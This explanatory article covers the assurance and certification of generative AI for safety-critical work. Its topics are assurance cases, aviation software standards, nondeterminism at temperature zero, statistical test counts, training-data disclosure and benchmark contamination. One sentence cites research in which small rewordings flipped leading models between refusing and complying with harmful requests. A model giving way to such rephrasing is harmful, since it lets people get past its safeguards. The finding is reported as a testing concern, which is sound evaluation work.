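# Assuring generative AI: randomness, training data, confidence scores, explanations and vendor updates

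## What does it take to assure or certify a system?

Assurance means producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised or independent body that a system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. Both practices developed around aircraft, railway signalling, nuclear plants and other machinery whose failures can kill people who had no chance to check the design. Companies now want to use generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) in some of the same settings. The established methods fit it badly, partly because its outputs vary from one run to the next and partly because its maker can change it after the assessment. Most of the evidence concerns language models, which generate text.

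### Claims, arguments and evidence

ISO's current vocabulary, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds. A claim is a true-or-false statement that specifies a property, its range, the uncertainty, and the duration and conditions under which it applies. "The chatbot is reliable" specifies none of these. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the claim should quantify how rarely harm will occur. By their standard, making an AI system more reliable is useful but not enough to assure it, because assurance needs a justified bound on failures.

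Engineers set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptable for its use. When the claim is about safety they call it a safety case. Here is a tiny invented one for a smoke detector in an aircraft's cargo hold:

- Claim: the detector sounds the cockpit alarm within 60 seconds of smoke entering the hold.
- Argument: smoke is hardest to detect when the hold is full and cold, so a detector that passes in those conditions will pass in easier ones.
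- Evidence: records of 200 smoke trials in a full, cold hold, each with an alarm inside 60 seconds.

The claim depends on the middle line as well as on the records. If humid air turns out to be harder for the detector than cold air, all 200 records are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim. A real case contains hundreds of such steps, with each claim supported by smaller ones until the smallest are supported directly by evidence. It also states its context (which aircraft, which hold) and its assumptions. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* gives a typical example, in which an argument that the designers have eliminated every identified hazard assumes that they have identified every credible one.

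Under the standard ISO/IEC 17000, certification is a third party's statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the specified requirements are met. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the standard's wording in two glossary entries, *Certification* and *Attestation*. Certification is not by itself a legal guarantee. A company that makes the same kind of statement about its own product is issuing a declaration, which is weaker than certification.

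*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) compares two ways certifiers decide whether to certify a system. In the safety-case approach, the applicant writes an argument that its particular system is safe, and the certifier examines it. This leaves room for new designs, but the certifier may accept a bad argument. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, for example, found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. In the standards approach, the applicant follows a published list of objectives. The list draws on decades of experience, but it changes slowly, and its writers rarely recorded why meeting the objectives should make a system safe. An unusual system may therefore meet every objective and still get too little scrutiny where it needs it most.

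Both routes also use the terms verification and validation. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes verification as checking that the builders built the system correctly, and validation as checking that they built the correct system for its intended use. A product can pass verification and fail validation. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, among "system failures", accidents that come wholly or partly from components that work as specified but interact in ways nobody foresaw. More testing against the same specification would not have helped much to prevent those crashes.

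### How aviation does it

The conventional method is at its strictest for airborne software. Regulators certify this software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, Rushby explains. The manufacturer first works out what could happen if each function failed, and the worst outcome sets the software's level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to E (no effect on safety). The DO-178C standard lists the objectives that the developer has to meet for each level. Holloway counts 71 at Level A and 26 at Level D. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts the standard as one way of complying with the law, but not the only one, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

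Assuring or certifying a system starts from a specification. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), developers at Level A refine the requirements for the whole system into high-level software requirements, then low-level ones, then source code, and they record the links in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and to a test, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly, because nobody has said what it is for. The links also let an assessor trace any behaviour of the program to a design document that accounts for it.

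The developer next has to run tests on the compiled program. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed for the FAA the argument implicit in DO-178C. In their account, in *Explicate ’78*, the developer has to show that the program complies with its requirements, is robust with respect to them, and is compatible with the computer on which it will fly. Such tests are informative because the same input produces the same output, so a second engineer can repeat a test and expect the same result. Zietsman notes that a test report supports an objective only if it demonstrates the property for which the applicant cites it, under the conditions in which the claim applies.

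Developers then freeze the configuration. They label each version of each item and control which version goes into which aircraft. Holloway and Graydon explain that without labels, no one could tell which program the evidence was about. They add that developers must also control their tools, because a different version of a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) might produce slightly different code from the same source. Developers can still modify approved software, but the FAA expects them to analyze what the change affects and then do any new verification the analysis calls for. If mechanics load the software in the field, someone must also be able to verify its part number once it is in the equipment.

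Testing alone would take too long to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Rushby reconstructs the target for such failures from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Suppose each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 ways to fail catastrophically. If none of those 100 failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, without other evidence, a system that completes a test without failure has about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. Supporting a rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years.

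Assessors need less testing when they know how a system was designed. If examining how it was built has already made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, a failure-free test supports an expectation that the system will run without failure for about ten times as long as the test. Operating experience can extend that period year by year. Assessors who cannot inspect the design lose this tenfold gain and must rely on testing when it is least efficient.

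One weakness of the method is that its targets are failure rates, while the objectives in DO-178C's predecessor, the edition Rushby examined, all concern correctness. It is not obvious how more proof of correctness lowers a failure rate. Rushby answers that it raises the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all, which limits how often the software can be expected to fail. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C, the current standard, often doesn't explain why a set of objectives is enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. Conventional assurance therefore rests partly on experience with a familiar kind of product, and that experience does not automatically carry over to a new kind.

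### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

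Sampling means picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens. Suppose a model has written "Tighten the fitting to" and is choosing among 40, 45 and 54 newton-metres, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of 40 rises to 87% and that of 54 falls below 2%. By convention, a temperature of zero means always taking the token with the highest score. The formula doesn't take into account which torque is correct, so if the model scores a wrong value highest, lowering the temperature makes the error more consistent.

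The scores come from billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, which developers set in two stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers use example conversations, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable results to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Nobody writes a rule at either stage for what the model should answer about a hydraulic fitting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers therefore discover what such a system can do after training it, whereas engineers of conventional systems define this beforehand.

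Training a leading model costs far more than most companies can spend, so they rent one. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or work and is responsible for the result. Usually the deployer uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or another host's machines and is reached through a programming interface (API). This split has no close parallel in avionics, where the applicant holds the evidence and controls the version. The field's vocabulary also fits this arrangement poorly, because ISO's definitions do not cover the assurance of services operated on an ongoing basis, and a hosted model is such a service.

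### An invented example: the maintenance assistant

Suppose an airline gives its technicians an assistant that answers questions using the maintenance manuals. A technician types a question, the airline's software finds the relevant passages and sends them with the question to a hosted model, and the model writes an answer. The airline is the deployer and another company is the provider. The airline sets one requirement, that the assistant give dangerous wrong answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions. An answer is dangerous if a technician who followed it could leave an aircraft unsafe. Misspelling a part name does not count, nor does saying that the manual has no answer.

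A failure rate of one in 1,000 is a modest target. Bloomfield and Rushby associate it with "weak" assurance, and at 500 questions a day it would still allow a dangerous answer every two days on average, so the airline would need inspections and second signatures to catch them. But the target can feasibly be tested. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer would happen only about 5% of the time, so such a run would be decent evidence that the rate is lower.

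That evidence depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, for tests of this kind, the questions must be a random draw from real use, the answers must be marked correctly, and the future must resemble the past. A list of questions made up by the project team would not be enough, nor would last year's questions if the airline has since bought a new aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches, trusting the model itself or surrounding it with simpler guards, and the airline needs a defensible bound for either one.

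*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations that learned systems can still fit the conventional certification process up to Level C for selected uses, such as a classifier that recognises runway signs. But that classifier performs a narrow task, and its developer controls its data and version, whereas the airline's assistant takes free-text questions and depends on a model that somebody else built. Even for learned systems in general, European aviation experts quoted by Zietsman describe the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed separate guidance for AI.

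Five problems with the assistant each undermine a different premise of the conventional method. Its outputs vary, so a tester who repeats a question cannot count on getting the same answer, as a tester of avionics can. An assessor could trace the behaviour of conventional software to a written specification, but the assistant's behaviour comes partly from training data that the airline can seldom inspect. The confidence score attached to an answer may not match how often such answers are true, although the conventional method assumes that evidence measures the property it is cited for. An explanation written by the model may not show what produced the answer, so reading it cannot replace inspecting a design. Finally, the provider can change the model after the assessment, whereas conventional approval applies to a fixed configuration.

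## How much of the difficulty comes from randomness?

Two technicians can ask the maintenance assistant the same question and get different answers. Some of this variation comes from sampling, which is deliberate and which an engineer can switch off by setting the temperature to zero. The answers can still vary after that, because the model's scores for possible next words can differ slightly from one run to the next. An assessor can still measure how often the assistant fails despite both kinds of variation.

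### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 at every step and ends with 1,000. If it adds in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 1,008, to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012.

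The order in which numbers are added depends on how much work the server has. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel, and the server sends them requests in groups called batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores. When a batch contains one row of four numbers, the software splits the row so that each core adds one pair. When it contains four rows, both cores have enough to do without splitting, so each core adds whole rows from left to right. The same row can therefore produce a different total when other rows arrive with it.

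Batch size in turn depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason that nearly all language-model services give varying outputs at temperature zero. The calculation of a model's scores normally has no step that depends on which parallel core finishes first, although unpredictable finishing order had been a common explanation. A GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a customer controls only one request in that set.

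A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. When the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

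Like batch size, prefix caching can change the order of addition and so the answer. With this technique, many servers reuse stored intermediate results when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several steps. Requests were sent one at a time at temperature zero, so batch size could not vary. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token. For one small model, turning caching on changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks, or 82.5% when the server used a compressed version of the model. The answer can therefore depend on what the server has stored, which the customer can't see.

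These changes mostly cancel out on average. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared answers to the same school mathematics problems with caching on and off. The text differed on 34–47% of prompts, but accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right (1.1–2.9%, depending on the model) as from right to wrong. The airline can therefore rely more on a claim about the overall rate of dangerous answers than on a promise about any one answer.

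Switching serving programs can affect results more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that the choice of program alone shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. They also examined 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which program they used. An assessor should treat the program and its settings as part of the system under test, just as aviation engineers control their compiler version.

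### What repeatability costs

Repeatable answers take longer to produce. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement, which is about 61.5% longer than normal. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the open-source serving program SGLang reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In the hardest of the SGLang tests, 50 trials gave 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in repeatable mode.

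Engineers who run their own servers can now remove both kinds of variation. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, describes a repeatable mode that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar beta option in another widely used program, lists the models tested and includes a warning about speed. Both programs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random picks. With the same seed, the same request gets the same answer even above temperature zero.

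These modes reduce output, so operators have a commercial reason to leave them off. When a request that required a repeatable answer joined ten ordinary ones in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell from 845 tokens a second to about 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their alternative keeps the fast routines but processes each new prompt alone and pads later batches to a fixed size. It produced 15–324% more output than the slower routines. It guarantees repeatable answers only while the weights, hardware and software stay the same. An airline that rents a hosted model would need the provider to adopt such a system.

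Repeatability would still help the airline. After an incident, an investigator could replay a technician's question and see the same answer, and engineers could reliably reproduce a fault while tracing its cause. But repeatability would not reduce the number of tests the airline needs.

### How many tests are enough?

Even with a repeatable assistant, nobody knows which question a technician will ask next. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a dangerous answer. Each question has its own probability of getting a dangerous answer, and *p* is the average over the questions technicians really ask. The individual probabilities are all 0 or 1 if the model is repeatable, but can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 if its answers vary. Checking one answer to each of many randomly drawn questions estimates *p* equally well in both cases, so random outputs don't rule out statistical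 assurance.

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The airline wants a clean run to be good evidence against a failure rate of *p* or worse. It therefore chooses *n* so that a system this bad would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

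Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the result is roughly 3/*p*. The last column below assumes an expert needs five minutes to mark each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |
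| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 250 million hours |

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the chance that this particular assistant meets the target. An assistant can also meet the target and fail the test. If its true rate were 1 in 3,000, three times better than the airline requires, it would give at least one dangerous answer in 63% of such test runs. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000. The airline could instead plan a test that allows one dangerous answer, but that takes about 4,740 questions. It has to choose the plan in advance, because adding questions until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

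Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years was for an even chance. The same calculation applies to conventional avionics, but its developers can add evidence about the design, which an assessor of a language model mostly lacks.

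### Why repeating questions adds little

The airline would learn little more from running 300 questions ten times each than from running them once, because if the assistant gets a question right once, it will probably get it right again. Repeating questions would save the effort of writing new ones, but the resulting 3,000 answers would only appear to be enough for the airline's target.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between questions. At 0, a repeat is as informative as a new question. At 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run. If a tester runs *N* questions *m* times each, the results are worth about

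*Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent tests. With 300 questions, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.9, this is 3,000/9.1, or about 330. Endless repetition would raise it only to 300/0.9, or about 333. By the 3/*p* rule, a clean result would then support a failure rate of roughly 1 in 110, far from the airline's 1 in 1,000.

Repeated runs of a model on the same problem often give highly correlated results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with an automatic judge marking the programs. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. These figures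 come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make repeats more informative.

A few repeats are still worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times in a pilot, which is enough to estimate the correlation, and then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose publishing the correlation beside every accuracy score, because the score alone does not show how inconsistent a system is. Repetition also makes sense when one question matters by itself, such as the torque for a particular fitting where a wrong answer would be disastrous. Running that question 299 times without an error supports a failure rate below 1 in 100 for that wording under the test conditions.

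### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to turn statistical testing into a formal certificate. They point out that the main AI laws and frameworks require developers to control risk without giving a number for how much risk is acceptable. Their procedure therefore starts with a public authority, which sets a maximum failure probability, *δ*, and the range of input variations for which it must hold. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then tests the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

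1. Draw a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each input, for example with added glare, and record the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether those confidence scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often an altered copy would cause an error.
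4. Average the estimates over the sample, add a margin for sampling error, and issue the certificate only if the total is no higher than *δ*.

None of this requires access to the model's weights, so an outside body could repeat the test. But the paper reports no new experiments. Its case study of an automatic emergency brake is an illustration without measured results, and its accuracy figures come from earlier studies of RoMA. On collision-avoidance networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. In a language-model test with simulated typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44%, and the exact figure was 94.61%. However, confidence scores from tests of that kind often fail the bell-curve check. When they do, the estimate may still be accurate, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

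The margin in step 4 is a serious practical obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution but, as they acknowledge, is very conservative. For 95% confidence and a margin of *t*, it requires ln 20/(2*t*²) samples, and *t* cannot be larger than *δ*. The airline's target therefore requires about 1.5 million samples, compared with 2,995 for a plain failure-free test. The braking example uses aviation's target of one in a billion, for which Levy and Perl mention 99% confidence. The formula then requires more than 2 billion billion samples.

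The certificate also measures only whether right answers are stable, because the test starts from inputs that the model already classifies correctly. It misses inputs that the model gets wrong. The airline would also have to adapt the test, since a free-text answer has no fixed list of wrong alternatives to score. Levy and Perl exclude fairness, explanations, deliberate attacks and inputs outside the declared range, and they require a new certificate after any material update. The airline can more easily adopt their first stage, which is to set an acceptable failure rate, and the conditions in which it applies, before anyone sees a test result.

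### The case for keeping generative AI out

Some engineers think no such test could justify using these models where lives are at stake. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for banning generative AI in weapons and argues that the same reasoning applies to every safety-critical system. The ban would last until developers can reliably predict hallucinations (fabricated output) and have realistic test environments.

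Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical answers contradict her premise that neural networks give a different output every time, even for the same input. Her stronger argument is that if nobody knows when a model will make something up, designers don't know which conditions to guard against. She compares this to self-driving cars, which have crashed about twice as often from braking for objects that weren't there as from missing real ones. Researchers don't agree on the cause. She doubts that human supervisors would solve the problem, because people who face many false alarms under time pressure tend to accept whatever the machine recommends. Much of her evidence about reasoning comes from GPT-4, released in 2023, but a model with better average scores can still fail unpredictably.

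Cummings also gives the case against a ban. Developers discovered the phantom braking only after cars had driven on real roads, and she accepts that generative systems can't mature in simulation alone. She proposes building physical test ranges and developing a new science of testing and certification.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, quote her warning and share much of it, but argue that engineers can build safety into the system around the model. In their design, the model proposes actions and separate software enforces hard limits on them. Engineers test the whole system against the worst plausible conditions, and monitoring switches control to a fallback when something goes wrong. The design is conceptual, so the paper does not show that it works in service. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, takes a position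 between the two. He thinks that using generative AI to control safety-critical behaviour directly would lack almost all the usual guarantees and should wait for long preparatory work, including laboratory research and shared standards. For other consequential uses, he recommends building a wider system that catches the model's errors.

The disagreement is partly about whether an assessor has to predict individual errors or only limit how often they happen. Limiting errors to 1 in 1,000 can be enough, because the airline can establish that rate without knowing which answers will be dangerous, and use inspections and second signatures to catch them. Testing can't establish a limit of one in a billion, so the assessor would need the understanding of failures that Cummings finds missing. Her objection is therefore strongest where one wrong output could kill someone before any safeguard catches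 it.

### A repeatable model can be repeatably wrong

Suppose the airline obtains an assistant that is perfectly repeatable but gives 54 newton-metres for a fitting when the manual specifies 40. Every technician who asks the question the same way will get 54, on every aircraft in the fleet. If the answers varied, a second technician might get 40 and notice the conflict. Removing randomness makes the error easier to reproduce once somebody has found it, but takes away one way of finding it.

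Randomness thus accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. The test counts above allow for it, but they still depend on Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions that the questions are representative, the marking is correct and the future resembles the past.

Representative questions must match technicians' phrasing as well as their topics. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Results on neatly written test questions may therefore not show how the assistant handles a technician's hurried abbreviations. The questions must also be new to the model, because having test questions or answers in its training data (contamination) can inflate the score.

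Marking errors weaken the result. If the markers overlook half of the dangerous answers, 2,995 clean results support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 500 answers are dangerous. Asking another language model to mark each answer many times helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

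Finally, the system has to stay the same. The result applies to the combination the airline tested: the model, the serving program and its settings, the search software and the manuals. If any of these changes, the airline needs either evidence that the change did not matter or a new test with another 2,995 questions.

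## What can an assessor find out about the training data?

If the maintenance assistant recommends 54 newton-metres for a fitting, an assessor can't trace the number to a written requirement, as they could in avionics. The training data largely take the place of a specification.

EASA has therefore extended assurance to the data. It uses the term learning assurance for evidence that the data and the learning process, as well as the code, are fit for the intended use. Its guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them sets out a framework for checking that the data used to train and verify a system are correct, complete and representative. EASA wrote this guidance for narrower learned systems and left language models for later, but an assessor can reasonably ask the same questions about any learned system.

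An airline that only needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 still needs to know about the training data, even if it tests the answers. The test requires questions that are new to the model, and whether they are new depends on what the training data contained. A few thousand random questions are also unlikely to include a rare condition that the data never covered, or a trigger phrase that somebody planted in the data.

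### Correct, complete and representative

The criteria are easiest to apply to a narrow system such as the runway-sign classifier. Its developer can declare an operational domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which the system is assured. Suppose the domain covers 720 combinations: 20 types of sign, four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and three distances. The images are correct if each has the right label, complete if they cover all 720 combinations, and representative if their mix resembles what the aircraft will meet at real airports. A second person can check all of this. EASA's two-year MLEAP project assembled methods for such checks, including ways to handle corner cases, the unusual conditions that a data set easily misses.

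Correctness is hard to define for web text. Nobody labels the text used in pre-training, because the next word of each document serves as the right answer. If a forum post gives 54 newton-metres for a fitting that needs 40, training rewards the model for predicting 54. Text that was correct when a crawler collected it can also become wrong when the manufacturer revises the manual. In human feedback, a label records which of two answers a person preferred, and a rater who has never worked on an aircraft may prefer the more fluent one. Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, can be more reliable than either when a program can check it, as with arithmetic or code, because the developer can then remove the errors. No program can check most advice about hydraulics, so one model's mistakes can end up in another's training data.

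To judge completeness, an assessor needs a list of what the data should cover. The airline could draw one up for its own purposes, with every aircraft type, system and maintenance task, but the provider built a general-purpose model and did not collect data against that list. Trillions of words of web text may still include very little about a particular landing gear, because maintenance manuals are often available only to a manufacturer's customers. Raters cover only the subjects on which the provider asked for ratings. Synthetic data can fill a gap if someone has noticed it.

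Whether training data is representative depends on how the model will be used. Judging that requires knowing what is in the data, as the provider does, and what technicians ask, as the airline does, and neither knows both. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites research suggesting that web crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. He adds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers without revealing how the crawlers choose pages. A technician who types abbreviations in Portuguese may write very differently from the typical author of the pages that such crawlers collect. Feedback and synthetic data also depend on prompts that somebody chose, which may look nothing like the questions asked in a hangar.

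The airline can apply all three criteria to the manuals that its own software searches. It can check that each passage comes from the current revision, that the collection covers every aircraft in the fleet, and that searches find the right pages for real questions. These checks are worth doing, but they do not cover the whole system, because the model's answer may come from its training instead of the passage.

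### What the law makes providers publish

Two laws now require providers to describe their training data publicly. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and the European Commission's template for it calls for the names of the main web domains scraped. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve items. According to Orr, these include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) also lists the data collection period, the dates of first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

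The collection period is probably the most useful item for the airline. Suppose a provider states that collection ended in March 2025, and the manufacturer changed a torque value that June. The model cannot have learned the new value from those data, so a correct answer has to come from the passage the airline's software supplies. The airline can write test questions about such changes.

Little else in the published notices is as specific. Orr describes OpenAI's California notice, which lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. An assessor can conclude that OpenAI used all five kinds, but cannot tell from the list whether aviation text is plentiful or accurate. California's law also gives providers a lot of discretion. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025)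 points out that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

Assessors can hardly check these descriptions from outside. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may have memorised a text without ever producing it, so failing to extract the text does not show that it was absent from the training data. Questioning a model also cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. The paper argues that legislators have named aims such as protecting personal information without requiring enough disclosure to achieve them. Someone who wants to know whether a provider used a particular document must at least be able to query the training data.

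Orr argues that knowing what is in a data set gives little insight into why the developer included it, so a longer list of contents would not satisfy him. He also argues that documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised decisions look planned. His objection applies to assurance because a list of sources is only evidence in an assurance case. The developer would also have to argue that those sources, filtered in that way, are suitable for the claim. Neither law requires the developer to make that argument.

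### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much large developers reveal. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Training data did badly:

| | Acquisition of data (12 indicators) | Properties of data (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
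| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

The five properties are the size of the data, the mix of languages, the mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access, and whether an outsider could replicate the data set from the description. Eight companies earned no points on any of them. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

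An airline choosing a provider can use these scores to see which ones are likely to answer its questions. The three companies with the highest overall scores sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers push for disclosure because they take on some of a model's risk. But the index awards points for disclosure, so a company could earn full marks for thoroughly describing unsuitable data. The scores also cover the companies' main models as of May 2025, which most of the companies have since replaced.

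### When the test is in the training data

A contaminated model can answer test questions from memory, so its score overstates how well it handles new ones. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, and its training data included the answers to 30% of a test. If it gets every leaked problem right, it will score 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%. Leaked questions also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. If half of the airline's 2,995 questions had leaked, and the model always got those right, a test with no failures would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 500.

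A model is contaminated in this sense if it was trained on the test's own questions and answers, because its score on them doesn't show how well it will answer other questions about the same pages of the maintenance manual. Training on the manual itself is not contamination, because it helps the model answer technicians' questions as well as the test's.

An assessor can detect contamination directly by searching the training data for the test. Normally only the provider can do this, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases and translations.

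Outsiders have to rely on indirect methods. They can ask the model to recite test material it should not know. Success is strong evidence of exposure, but failure proves little, for the reason Shen and colleagues give. They can also remove information needed to solve a problem and see whether the model solves it anyway, or compare scores on old problems with scores on similar ones written after the training data were collected, although a gap might also mean that the newer problems are harder.

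### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the program as it stood before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after having each of 1,699 candidate problems reviewed by three engineers, and companies widely used it to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

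One reason was contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers gave GPT-5 the full details of each problem and had it question three other models over 15 turns. An automatic judge rated how much problem-specific information those models revealed, and a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in the worst cases. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of some problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

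The other reason was that many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with any other name would fail. This flaw makes the effect of contamination worse, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the name, which gives it an advantage over an equally skilled model that was not. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In at least one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail that the tests required but the description did not.

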